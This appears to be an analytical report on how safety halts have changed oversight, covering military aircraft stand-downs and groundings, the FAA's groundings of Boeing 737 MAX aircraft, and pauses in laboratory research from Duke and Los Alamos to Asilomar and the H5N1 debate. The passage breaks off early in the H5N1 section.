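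A good study of stand-downs would compare units that halted with similar units that did not, or use differences in the dates when units halted. The Army's figures are only a before-and-after comparison, and Rugen's preference for a stand-up was a professional judgment. Accidents are also too rare to show an effect quickly. A service with 10 accidents a year would need about four and a half years of records on each side of a stand-down to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that it had permanently halved the accident rate. Another stand-down usually takes place before that much time has passed.

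A simpler safeguard is to check whether an increase in accidents is unusual before responding to it. *Time for an Aviation Safety Stand Down?*, by the naval blogger cdrsalamander, examined a recent call for a Navy stand-down and found that the accident rate for fiscal 2025 was only just above the range expected from chance.

### Two ways to stop an Apache

In 2026 the Army used two different kinds of halt on its Apache helicopters. In April it identified 70 transmissions that might be faulty and told units not to fly the affected aircraft until they were repaired. It added ten more in July, according to *US Army attack helicopters crashing at historically high rate amid mechanical issues* (Winkie, 2026). Together the two orders covered about a tenth of the fleet.

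Then on 12 August an Apache crashed in Texas, killing two soldiers. Two days later the Army stopped Apache training flights everywhere except in units deployed to the Middle East. By 17 August a memo had said that the pause would end that week, according to Novelly (2026) in *Army’s Apache grounding prompted by deadly Texas crash will end this week*. It ended on 19 August, while investigators were still looking for the cause of the crash, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Army resumes Apache helicopter training missions after Texas crash that killed 2*. An official told Novelly that the transmission fault had played no part in the crash.

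The transmission order is much easier to defend than the August pause because it grounds only the aircraft that may be dangerous, and only until they are repaired. The pause covered far more aircraft for five days, and the Army has not published its safety review's findings. Two years after the stand-up, the Apache's major crash rate was nearly as high as before. By Winkie's estimate, it was about 6.2 per 100,000 hours in fiscal 2026 up to mid-August, compared with 7.0 in fiscal 2024.

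### The Osprey grounding

The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward to fly like an airplane. On 29 November 2023 a gearbox failed on an Air Force Osprey near the Japanese island of Yakushima, and the aircraft crashed, killing all eight people aboard. Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), which manages the aircraft for the Marine Corps, Navy and Air Force, grounded every Osprey in December and lifted the order in March 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *V-22 Osprey Aircraft* (2025).

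NAVAIR had not yet replaced the type of gear that failed, and each service wrote its own plan for returning to flight. Ospreys in Japan at first had to stay near their bases (Yamaguchi, 2024, *US, Japanese forces to resume Osprey flights in Japan after crash*). By May 2024 all Ospreys had to remain within 30 minutes of a suitable airfield, and in September 2025 this limit still applied to the Navy and Air Force.

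In November 2024 a gear failed on another Air Force Osprey, which landed safely. NAVAIR briefly halted flights again and had units check the hours on every gearbox. Most such failures had occurred early in a gear's life, so aircraft with newer gears faced extra restrictions, according to The Air Current.

Impurities in the steel probably caused both failures. The Air Current reports that NAVAIR had known of this danger for more than a decade without telling the people who flew the aircraft. A cleaner steel should make such failures 85 percent less likely, but an official assessment from December 2024 still rated the remaining risk as "serious". The refit should take until 2033, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy and GAO Reports Fault Material Issues, Poor Coordination Between Services* (2025). Shephard's *V-22 Osprey safety upgrade moves towards wider fleet installation* reports that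 NAVAIR is also installing vibration sensors in the gearboxes and has ordered 73 more sets.

A smaller halt earlier in 2023 probably did more to fix a specific fault. Since 2010, clutches on some Ospreys had been slipping and then re-engaging violently, which caused a crash that killed five Marines in June 2022. *Undisclosed number of Ospreys grounded until clutch-related part fixed* (Losey, 2023) reports that in February 2023 the services grounded some of the aircraft until mechanics had replaced a clutch-related part. NAVAIR also required mechanics to replace any clutch with more than 800 flight hours. NAVAIR later found in a review that the slipping had continued until this limit took effect.

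Two official reviews of the Osprey came out on 12 December 2025. NAVAIR had ordered its own in September 2023 (NAVAIR, 2025), two months before the Yakushima crash, so the grounding cannot have prompted it. The review reaffirmed that the Osprey was airworthy under existing controls and made 32 recommendations. But it also found that the program had often identified risks without working to remove them. The Osprey had twelve unresolved risks that could each destroy an aircraft and were likely to occur at least once per million flight hours, more such risks than any other Navy aircraft had.

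The other review, GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025), found 28 serious or medium risks still unresolved, with a median age of about nine years. The rate of serious accidents also rose between fiscal 2015–2022 and fiscal 2023–2024, from 8.6 to 13.9 per 100,000 flight hours in the Marine Corps and from 50.6 to 88.7 in the Air Force, according to GAO's testimony to Congress, also titled *Osprey Aircraft* (Moldafsky, 2026). These rates also count accidents less severe than Class A, so they can't be compared with the Army's Class A figures.

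SLDinfo's *Putting the Osprey in the Dock* (2025), a commentary defending the aircraft, objects that two years is too short to show a trend and that the Marine version is about as safe as other Marine aircraft. The second point is right for Class A accidents. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Marine version averaged 2.56 per 100,000 flight hours over ten years, compared with 2.67 for all Marine aircraft. But the Air Force version averaged 11.55, seven times the Air Force's overall rate. The short period also means that GAO's figures can't be used to judge the grounding, since they end in September 2024, six months after the grounding ended.

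GAO counted four fatal crashes between 2022 and its December 2025 report, none of them after the grounding. This is encouraging, but the flight limits probably did more to prevent crashes than the three months on the ground. The pilot at Yakushima had received several warnings before trying to land, and the 30-minute rule keeps aircraft near an airfield in case of a warning.

### Oversight after the halts

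In 2024 the Osprey program began assigning named owners, completion dates and funding sources to its safety work. Moldafsky told Congress that these plans left out risks from inexperienced crews and overworked mechanics, and that NAVAIR's changes focused on the Navy and Marine versions. The services had still not decided who should check that known risks were being resolved. GAO recommended an oversight structure to do this, and the Pentagon agreed, but in July 2026 GAO listed that recommendation and its four others as open.

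The five tests from the start give these results.

| Test | Navy ships, 2017 | Army aviation, 2023 | Osprey, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner with authority | Met: a command in Japan oversees certification | Not met: no new post or power | Partially met: owners for aircraft faults, not for crew and maintenance risks |
| Restart condition, written and met | Not met: a time limit only | Partially met: written and met, but only required attendance | Partially met: return plans with flight limits, gears not yet replaced |
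| Power to stop the work again | Partially met: certification can keep a ship in port unless commanders waive it | Met: the Army paused Apache training in 2026 | Met: NAVAIR halted flights again in 2024 |
| Staff and money | Partially met: more training, larger crew shortages | Not met: no lasting resources announced | Partially met: new gears and sensors, maintenance staff still short |
| Survived two years | Met: training changes still in place in 2021 | Not met: the Army changed its approach within a year | Partially met: flight limits lasted, wider oversight unfinished |

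The Navy made the most lasting changes of these cases, but the pause itself contributed little to them. It focused attention on safety for a day. The new command and the certification changes came from the reviews, and Richardson could have ordered Davidson's review without the pause. The pause may have helped show that the Navy took the deaths seriously, which could have made later changes easier to impose, but the collisions alone had put the Navy under heavy pressure from Congress.

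Halts for inspection are easier to justify. The clutch and transmission groundings each removed suspect parts from service, and flying those aircraft before they were repaired would have exposed crews to a known danger. But replacing a part is much simpler than fixing a shortage of experienced pilots, and a long grounding can make that shortage worse because pilots lose flying time.

The Army also passed up a way to spot unsafe flying without halting flights. In 2005 the Defense Secretary told the services to analyse recordings from routine flights. The Army developed a program to do this but cut its funding in 2018, just before the first units were due to receive it. An opinion article in the Combat Readiness Center's newsletter argued that such analysis could have revealed the Apache pedal problem early enough to save three helicopters. The Air Force already analyses about 22,000 flights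 a month. In early 2026 it introduced a forecasting tool that helps commanders see which factors are raising their units' accident risk, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents*.

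## What did grounding Boeing's aircraft change in FAA oversight?

The FAA grounds aircraft that belong to airlines and that only the manufacturer can redesign, unlike the Army and NAVAIR, which ground aircraft their own services fly. The FAA therefore has to get other organisations to do the work needed to end a grounding. It grounded the whole 737 MAX fleet from March 2019 to November 2020, and most 737-9s, one version of the MAX, for about three weeks in January 2024.

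### How a grounding starts and ends

The FAA approves an airliner at three levels. A type certificate covers the design, a production certificate covers the factory and its quality checks, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that a particular finished aircraft is safe to operate. Boeing can't deliver an aircraft without an airworthiness certificate.

The FAA has several ways to stop an aircraft type from flying. It can suspend the type certificate, as it did with the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 in 1979, or issue an emergency order, as it did with the MAX in 2019. It can also do what it did in 2024 and issue an emergency airworthiness directive, which bars further flight until airlines have done specified work. A directive therefore includes some form of restart condition from the start, whereas in 1979 and 2019 the FAA grounded the aircraft first and worked out the condition afterwards.

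On 25 May 1979 an engine and its mounting tore off an American Airlines DC-10 at Chicago, and 273 people died. The FAA grounded the DC-10 on 6 June by suspending its type certificate, which it restored 37 days later. By then investigators had found that airlines were cracking the mountings by using forklifts to remove them together with the engines, and airlines had inspected their fleets for damage. This dealt with the fault, but the accident investigators also blamed the FAA's surveillance for missing the practice, and a National Academy of Sciences committee warned in 1980 that the agency's technical knowledge had fallen behind the industry's. Investigators made very similar criticisms after both Boeing groundings.

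A grounding takes longer to end when the aircraft needs a redesign. The FAA took the MAX through these steps:

1. Boeing submitted its design changes and a safety assessment, which FAA staff and an independent panel reviewed.
2. FAA pilots and engineers tested the changes in three days of flights, ending on 1 July 2020.
3. The FAA published the proposed changes for 45 days of public comment. Regulators from the US, Canada, Brazil and the European Union spent nine days evaluating the pilot training.
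4. The FAA issued a final directive, set the training requirements and lifted the grounding order.
5. Airlines modified their aircraft, trained their pilots and did maintenance on the aircraft they had parked.

Each country then made its own decision about letting the MAX fly.

### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

The FAA does not do all of its certification work itself. Since 2009 it has run a program called Organization Designation Authorization, in which a company's employees carry out tasks on the agency's behalf. At Boeing they inspect aircraft, issue airworthiness certificates and make engineering decisions about parts that don't match the approved design, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024). (The inspector general audits the Transportation Department, which includes the FAA.)

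Delegation exists largely because the FAA has too few people. Final assembly alone involves more than 2,400 processes for the 737 and 4,400 for the 787, and Boeing's staff are on site and know them well. But the employees who can hold up a delivery work for the company that wants to make it, which can put them under pressure to approve the aircraft. FAA managers told the inspector general that this pressure is probably greatest at the final inspection, because the airworthiness certificate is the last thing Boeing needs before it can hand over the aircraft.

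Delegation also affects how well the FAA understands a design. In February 2021, the DOT Office of Inspector General reported that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS, the flight control software involved in both MAX crashes, until after the first crash. The office also found that the structure of Boeing's delegated unit did not ensure that its staff were independent enough.

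### The 737 MAX, March 2019 to November 2020

The FAA was slow to ground the MAX. On 12 March 2019, two days after the second crash, it said its review provided "no basis" for a grounding. It grounded the plane the next day, citing evidence from the crash site and better satellite data. By then regulators in dozens of countries, including Canada, had acted, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019).

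About 387 MAX aircraft were in service worldwide, 72 of them registered in the US. The two crashes had killed 346 people. In both, the flight-control software MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The redesigned software compares two sensors, acts only once each time they show the nose is too high, and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it. Airlines also had to install new display software, move some wiring, test the sensors and fly each aircraft without passengers before returning it to service.

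In April 2019 the FAA expected to receive Boeing's final software within weeks, but in June it found another risk that Boeing had to fix. In January 2020 Boeing estimated its own costs from the long halt at about $18.6 billion, including compensation for airlines and the extra expense of building aircraft more slowly.

The grounding gave the FAA considerable leverage over the aircraft and its pilots' training. Boeing had marketed the MAX as needing no simulator training for pilots who already flew the older 737, because that training is expensive for airlines. In January 2020, while the MAX was still grounded, Boeing recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots, and the FAA then required it. Boeing probably would not have recommended this if the MAX had still been flying.

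The condition for ending the grounding applied only to the aircraft, not to the FAA. The agency set up a review of how it had certified the MAX's flight controls, with experts from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, which also examined its delegation of certification work to Boeing. But the FAA said from the start that the MAX's return did not depend on the review. This was reasonable if the only aim was to make the aircraft safe, but it meant the grounding put no pressure on the FAA to reform.

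### What the first grounding left behind

The main reform was the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020. It required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and required the FAA to limit companies' interference with employees who do work on the FAA's behalf. It also ordered an expert review of safety at companies with delegated authority.

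Congress passed the law about a month after the FAA lifted the grounding, so nobody had made the MAX's return depend on it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Statements on DOT Inspector General’s Second Report* (2021) links the law to an investigation that the committee began shortly after the second crash. The long halt may have helped by keeping the MAX in the news, for instance when Boeing handed over embarrassing internal messages in October 2019 and more documents in January 2020. But the 346 deaths would probably have led to a law anyway.

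The FAA was slow to carry out the changes. It issued rules on interference in September 2022 and convened the expert panel in early 2023, and the panel reported in February 2024. Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations from 2021 were still open in 2026. One was to update the rule on how far a new version of an old aircraft must meet current standards. That rule matters because the MAX is a version of a 1960s design.

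The grounding led directly to one change in oversight. In November 2019, the FAA took over MAX airworthiness certificates from Boeing. It did the same for the 787 in February 2022 because of manufacturing defects.

The FAA had no written criteria for giving this job back. In August 2023, after more than 900 inspections, FAA officials began the process of returning it to Boeing. The official who drafted the request told auditors that quality had steadily improved. When the DOT Office of Inspector General analysed that official's own inspection data, it found the opposite. The average number of problems per aircraft had been rising by 0.091 a month, or nearly three extra problems per aircraft between December 2020 and July 2023. (Some of the rise could mean that inspectors were getting better at finding faults, but that wouldn't support a claim of improvement either.)

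The managers behind the request also didn't know that colleagues were investigating complaints of pressure on Boeing's delegated staff. Boeing had reported 34 such complaints, and the FAA had closed only 14. A reorganisation in March 2023 had put the teams overseeing Boeing under the same management so that they would share this kind of information.

The audits had similar weaknesses. Over three years the FAA carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers, when its rules required 54. But inspectors mostly chose for themselves what to look at, and usually visited during the first shift on weekdays. They recorded 107 failures in inspection and testing at the 737 plant but classed only three as systemic, so Boeing often didn't have to find out why the others had happened. The inspector general made 16 recommendations, including setting specific and measurable criteria for returning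 the certificates, and the FAA agreed to all of them.

### The 737-9, January 2024

Senior FAA officials had not yet approved the August 2023 request when an Alaska Airlines 737-9 lost a door plug while climbing out of Portland on 5 January 2024. A door plug is a panel that fills an unused exit. Eight people had minor injuries. The aircraft was about three months old.

The NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) explains how the blowout happened. In September 2023, workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, opened the plug to repair some rivets and didn't file the required record. Other workers closed it the next day, when nobody from the team trained to close such plugs was working. Without the record, nobody inspected the work, and the aircraft left the factory without the four bolts that should have held the plug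 in place.

Only FAA employees could issue MAX airworthiness certificates at that time, so the FAA must have cleared this aircraft itself. Issuing these certificates was the main power it had kept after the first grounding, but this check came at the end of the production line, where the missing bolts were hard to see. An inspector would have had a much better chance of catching the mistake in September, while the work was under way.

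The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the day after the blowout. It first estimated that inspections would take four to eight hours per aircraft, according to its *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024). But Boeing had to rewrite its instructions, and the agency then required data from 40 trial inspections before approving the final version on 24 January (FAA, 2024). Airlines had to inspect the bolts, guide tracks, fittings and dozens of other parts, retighten fasteners and repair any damage. The first aircraft flew passengers again on 26 January.

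This restart condition was much clearer than the one the MAX had in 2019, and the halt was much cheaper. United Airlines said the grounding cost it about $200 million in the first quarter of 2024, and Boeing paid Alaska Airlines about $160 million in initial compensation.

The process only confirmed that each plug matched the original design, which the FAA considered safe, and did not change that design. Nearly a year and a half later, in June 2025, the NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* recommended that Boeing and the FAA finish certifying a design change to ensure that workers close the plugs completely, and then fit it to aircraft already in service.

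The NTSB named Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its workers as the probable cause of the accident. It also blamed the FAA, whose audits and surveillance had failed to make Boeing address repeated problems in how it recorded the removal of parts. The NTSB found that in the two years before the accident, the FAA had not formally overseen Boeing's safety management system, its process for identifying hazards before they cause accidents. The inspector general had found that the FAA audited this system only once, in June 2021.

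### The production cap and Boeing's plan

On the day it approved the inspections, the FAA also told Boeing it would not allow any increase in MAX production or any new production line until it was satisfied that Boeing had resolved its quality problems. In practice, the limit was 38 aircraft a month.

Most of the work on the factory took place under this cap, after the 737-9 was flying again. The FAA put more inspectors in the Renton plant and at Spirit AeroSystems, which built the fuselages. A six-week audit found violations in how the two companies controlled manufacturing and handled and stored parts. In late February the FAA gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan. The plan Boeing delivered in May included clearer work instructions, more training, closer supervision of suppliers and more internal audits. Senior FAA leaders then met Boeing every week to review its performance figures.

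The FAA raised the cap to 42 in October 2025 and backed an increase to 47 in May 2026, according to *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026). Over the same period, the agency restored Boeing's authority to certify its 737 MAX and 787 planes.

| Date | MAX production limit per month | Who issues MAX airworthiness certificates |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | No FAA cap | FAA |
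| January 2024 | 38 | FAA |
| September 2025 | 38 | FAA and Boeing in alternate weeks |
| October 2025 | 42 | FAA and Boeing in alternate weeks |
| May 2026 | 47 | FAA and Boeing in alternate weeks |
| July 2026 | 47 | Boeing |

In September 2026, Boeing was still struggling to build 47 of its 737 MAX jets a month. Its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, blamed the company's own wing production, according to Airways Magazine's *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*. Boeing wants to reach 52 a month in 2027, which requires a new assembly line in Everett, Washington. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reports that by late November the FAA had added the 737 to the Everett factory's production certificate, but Boeing still had to complete an audit before delivering aircraft from the line.

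### Did the cap give the FAA its leverage?

The 2024 halt mostly fixed the aircraft. Airlines checked every grounded 737-9 for the fault that had caused the accident, although the design improvement came later. The halt could not also have fixed the factory, because it ended before the FAA had finished its audit. One interpretation is that the production cap gave the FAA leverage over the factory.

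The cap could cost Boeing much more than a fine. If Boeing earns roughly $50 million from each MAX, building 38 a month instead of 47 would cost it more than $5 billion a year. By comparison, in September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations that included the door plug, according to Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*.

But the cap didn't limit production for more than a year. Investigations and a strike of almost eight weeks kept production well below the cap of 38 a month in 2024, and Boeing only reached it in the second quarter of 2025. If the cap changed Boeing's behaviour before then, it was because the company expected to need permission later. This is plausible, since Boeing's recovery depended on building more aircraft, but it is harder to show than a direct effect.

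Boeing also had other reasons to improve. Its airline customers were angry, Congress was holding hearings, and Ortberg took over as chief executive in August 2024. Some of the slowdown after the accident might have happened without an FAA order. No similar manufacturer went through the same crisis without a cap, so it isn't possible to separate the cap's effect from these other causes.

From late 2019 the FAA could refuse a certificate to any new MAX, arguably a stronger power than a limit on growth. Yet the number of problems per aircraft kept rising in the years before the accident, so the power to stop work doesn't seem to have been enough. In 2024 the FAA took a new approach by combining a restriction Boeing badly wanted to escape with an audit, a plan and regular checks on progress. The cap probably helped, but mostly because it gave Boeing a reason to carry out specific demands. It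 would have been even stronger if the FAA had said in January 2024 what level of quality would satisfy it.

### Returning the certificates

The FAA used a better method than in 2023 to return the job of issuing certificates to Boeing. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025), so the agency could compare what each side's inspectors found on similar aircraft. After eight months it judged the findings comparable, and it let Boeing issue all the certificates from 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026).

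The comparison is limited because Boeing's inspectors knew the FAA was checking them and may have been unusually careful. Similar results at the final inspection also don't show that either side would notice a fault like the missing bolts, which the FAA's own final inspection had not caught. When the FAA announced the decision, it did not say how close the two sets of findings had to be.

A better argument for the change is that it frees FAA inspectors to watch critical assembly work and look for trends in defects, which the agency says they are now doing. If so, this addresses the weakness that the door plug failure exposed, and returning the certificates could improve oversight even though Boeing regains some authority. But this attention may fade. The NTSB also asked the FAA in 2025 to rebuild the systems it uses to track recurring faults. Until it does, inspectors who spend more time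 on the factory floor may just produce more isolated findings.

The FAA appears to have become stricter about designs. When it approved another version, the MAX-7, in August 2026 after almost a decade of review, the FAA (2026) said it had done or directly reviewed much of the work on flight controls, safety assessments and crew alerts. It had understood MCAS poorly in these areas. In October it certified the larger MAX 10, which triggered new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*. Congress had imposed those requirements in December 2022, in return for exempting the two new versions from the 2020 law's deadline on cockpit alerts.

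### The five tests

| Test | 737 MAX, 2019–20 | 737-9, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner with authority | Partially met: the FAA kept the certificates, but its Boeing teams didn't share information | Met: the Administrator limited production and demanded a plan |
| Restart condition, written and met | Met: design changes and training, though settled during the halt | Partially met: precise for the aircraft, vague for production |
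| Power to stop the work again | Met: the FAA grounded the 737-9 in 2024 | Met: the FAA can still ground aircraft and withhold approval of new lines |
| Staff and money | Partially met: many more audits than required, but poorly targeted | Partially met: more inspectors in factories, fault tracking still inadequate in 2025 |
| Survived two years | Met: the law remains, and the FAA issued every MAX certificate until September 2025 | Partially met: reviews of production increases continued into 2026, but the FAA had relaxed its controls |

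The 2019 grounding does well on these tests, but the oversight structure it produced failed to catch the next serious fault. The FAA had kept a real power for four years but used it at a point in production where it couldn't see the problem.

FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told Reuters in July 2026 that he wanted decisions about Boeing to be "more collaborative" without softening the rules. The Everett audit is an early test of that approach, because Boeing needs the new line to reach 52 aircraft a month. The FAA must also decide by mid-2028 whether to renew Boeing's delegated authority, which it extended for three years in 2025.

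## Have pauses in laboratory research left lasting rules?

The FAA can ground any airliner in the US, whoever owns it. Regulators of US laboratories usually have less power, because most rules on risky research are conditions of federal grants. They can withhold federal funding from an experiment, but often can't stop it if someone else pays. Research pauses have lasted from a few days to more than three years, and the longest ones have not left the strongest rules.

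### Four days at Duke, three at Johns Hopkins

US universities that study human subjects have institutional review boards, committees that approve each study and monitor it. A university also signs an "assurance", an agreement with the government to follow the rules on human research. If regulators suspend the assurance, all research that needs a board's approval effectively stops (Institute of Medicine, *Preserving Public Trust*, 2001).

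In December 1998 the federal Office for Protection from Research Risks (OPRR) made a routine visit to Duke University Medical Center. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Government halts Duke's human research* (1999), OPRR found that the center's only review board sometimes met without a quorum, kept inconsistent records and did not properly re-examine studies already under way. Two managers from Duke's grants office sat on the board, which was a conflict of interest. OPRR also thought Duke did too much research for one board to oversee.

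Duke sent OPRR a plan in February and an update in April, and OPRR found both inadequate. On 10 May 1999, OPRR barred Duke from enrolling new people in federally funded studies. Participants already enrolled could continue only if that was best for them. According to Duke Health's *Duke Medical Center Acts to Strengthen Procedures for Human Subject Studies*, Duke applied the same halt to studies without federal funding. About 2,000 studies stopped in all.

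A 12-person task force wrote a new plan that week, and OPRR lifted the ban on 14 May. Duke had to open a second board by 1 June and send OPRR a progress report every quarter. Duke also promised to hire a full-time administrator and more staff, train its researchers, and re-review studies the original board had approved at the questionable meetings.

Duke is one of the clearest cases of a pause giving an overseer leverage. The medical center had known for five months that OPRR wanted a second board, but acted quickly only after its research stopped. A firm deadline backed by a threat might also have worked. One Duke researcher told the Chronicle he wished OPRR had said "You have to do this now-or else".

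The halt also affected other universities. Emory University re-examined its procedures afterwards and changed some, without having to stop any research. Regulators halted research at seven more centers within a year, according to the Institute of Medicine. One was Virginia Commonwealth University, which went from one board to three before regulators lifted the last restrictions in December 2000 (VCU News, 2000).

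In June 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy laboratory technician, died after inhaling hexamethonium in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which had replaced OPRR, inspected the university in July. OHRP (2001) found that neither the researchers nor the board had obtained published evidence linking the chemical to lung damage, although a routine database search would have found it. The first volunteer had a cough and shortness of breath, and the researchers gave the chemical to more people before those symptoms cleared up and before telling the board.

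The inspectors also found that subcommittees had handled most new studies without the full-board discussion that the rules required. The medical school's boards had no minutes for 18 of their last 21 meetings.

On 19 July OHRP suspended federally funded human research at Hopkins and its partner institutions. Hopkins called the order "unwarranted, unnecessary, paralyzing and precipitous", according to California Healthline's *Johns Hopkins University Ordered to Halt Human Research*. Hopkins submitted a plan two days later, and OHRP accepted it the next day.

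OHRP's terms for lifting the Hopkins suspension were better designed than those at Duke. OHRP (2001) let studies restart at once if a full board had individually discussed and approved them in the past year, or if they were low-risk enough not to need a full meeting. About 750 studies qualified. Hopkins regained its general permission by making a plan, but every other study stayed suspended until a board had given it the proper review it had missed.

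OHRP inspected the medical school again in June 2002 and found a "markedly enhanced system", with four boards instead of two, more staff and a new vice dean responsible for clinical research. It then removed the remaining restrictions (OHRP, 2002). The halt had lasted three days for many studies, but the conditions attached to restarting lasted 13 months. Most of the improvement came during those months, much as Boeing's factory improved under a production cap after the 737-9 was flying again.

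The regulator, OHRP, had also failed to reply to a December 2000 report from Hopkins by the time Roche died. OHRP also admitted that the university's written policies had not shown that full boards were skipping most reviews. It learned this only by interviewing members and listening to recordings of meetings.

There is less evidence about how Duke's reforms held up. In 2003 Borror and Carome, writing for OHRP, closed a later case at Duke after accepting the university's corrective actions. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, suspended seven grants in Duke's psychiatry department over the safety of participants. Akst's *NIH Suspended Duke University Grants Amid Misconduct Allegations* reports that NIH later reinstated them. In *Grants to Duke Suspended Amid Concern for Patient Safety*, Michael Carome, who had handled the 1999 case for OPRR,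 called the new problems "really reminiscent" of the old ones. But trouble in one department 19 years later is weak evidence about whether the second board was worth having.

### Seven months at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico designs and maintains US nuclear weapons. The University of California ran it under contract, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, oversaw it. In the summer of 2004 a laser partially blinded a student, and staff reported two classified computer disks missing. On 16 July the laboratory's director stopped all work except activities he designated critical.

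GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) describes how the laboratory restarted. Managers and NNSA officials sorted 384 activities by risk:

- 341 were low risk, such as office work and unclassified computing. Almost all had resumed by mid-August.
- 25 were moderately hazardous, such as light laboratory work. Almost all resumed between late August and November.
- 18 were the most hazardous, including work with nuclear materials or classified disks. Almost all resumed between October and February 2005.

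Teams looked for hazards before each restart. They listed more than 3,400 concerns and had to resolve over 400 of them before the affected work could resume. NNSA's local manager personally approved the restart of all work above low risk.

This is a sensible way to restart a large institution, because employees such as accountants can return to work before the plutonium inspections are finished. But managers could exempt any activity they considered essential, however dangerous it was. Some explosive tests for weapons programs continued throughout under special supervision, and the laboratory did not clear the last of these for normal operation until May 2005. Other exemptions are easy to defend, such as one that let the laboratory ship nuclear fuel to France. Officials said this shipment avoided a delay of several years and $1 billion in costs.

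Los Alamos estimated that the halt cost $121 million, while NNSA put the upper limit at $370 million. The laboratory's formula used average wages and the share of each unit's work that had stopped, and it left out most support costs. NNSA treated a whole unit as idle until its last activity had resumed. GAO could not determine the true cost because the laboratory had not given staff a separate code for recording time spent on the stand-down. Neither estimate covers disruptions such as the cancellation of a Los Alamos training session for international nuclear inspectors, some of whom went into the field without it.

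SecurityInfoWatch reported after the investigation that the missing disks had never existed. According to AP's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly*, the laboratory said it might have solved the mystery quickly if two employees had not falsified an inventory sheet. The halt still had some basis, since the student's injury was real and followed a year of other accidents, including two in which workers were nearly electrocuted. But NNSA's local manager had already discussed standing down one facility at a time, which might have dealt with the accidents at a much lower cost.

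Safety and security improved in some ways. By March 2005 the laboratory had destroyed about 15,000 classified disks and drives and moved the other 20,000 into 20 central vaults, so fewer items could go missing and they were kept in fewer places. Reported security incidents fell from 18 in 2005 to four in 2007, according to Government Executive's *Los Alamos National Lab improves information security* (2008). But GAO's data ended in June 2007, and the auditors thought the period was too short to show a trend.

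But safety and security problems continued. GAO found that employees had ignored procedures in at least three serious accidents after the stand-down began. One worker inhaled acid fumes, went to hospital and didn't tell managers for seven weeks. In October 2006 police found classified documents and a memory stick at a contract worker's home. GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008), published in January, reported that only two of the laboratory's 19 nuclear facilities had safety documents that met the rules. In a second report with the same title, published that June, GAO doubted that the security improvements would last, because the laboratory had planned its main corrective actions only up to December.

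The largest change in oversight was a new contractor. A consortium that included the University of California and the engineering company Bechtel took over in June 2006. But the Department of Energy had decided in 2003, a year before the stand-down, to open the contract to competition, so the stand-down did not cause the change.

### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

Duke, Hopkins and Los Alamos each had someone with the authority to order a halt. A whole field may have no such person, and the best-known field-wide pause began with a letter.

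In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread the genes, so Berg postponed the experiment.

In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumors, to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and proposed an international meeting for early the next year. They did not ask for other recombinant DNA work to stop, but they urged caution with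 some of it. No one is known to have broken the pause, although nobody had the power to enforce it.

About 140 people, mostly molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead with safeguards matched to the estimated risk. Some safeguards were physical, such as sealed cabinets and rooms with lowered air pressure. Others were biological, with researchers using strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The group advised against a few experiments altogether.

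NIH had already created its advisory committee in October 1974, and the committee first met the day after Asilomar ended. The committee turned the conference's rough scheme into detailed guidelines, which NIH issued in June 1976. Institutions with NIH funding also had to set up local biosafety committees.

These rules have lasted nearly 50 years. NIH began to relax them in 1978 as evidence suggested that most experiments were safer than people had feared, but it kept the framework. According to NIH (2026), institutions must now register a biosafety committee and report significant accidents within 30 days, or immediately for the more dangerous exposures. In August 2026 NIH proposed to replace the guidelines. The proposal, set out in *Request for Comment* (2026), would keep the local committees and reduce paperwork for low-risk research, but extend the rules to all biohazards, including natural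 pathogens and toxins.

### The H5N1 pause, 2012 to 2013

H5N1 bird flu kills a large share of the people known to have caught it but rarely spreads from person to person. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. They wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. A US advisory board was alarmed and recommended that journals leave out key details when publishing the work.

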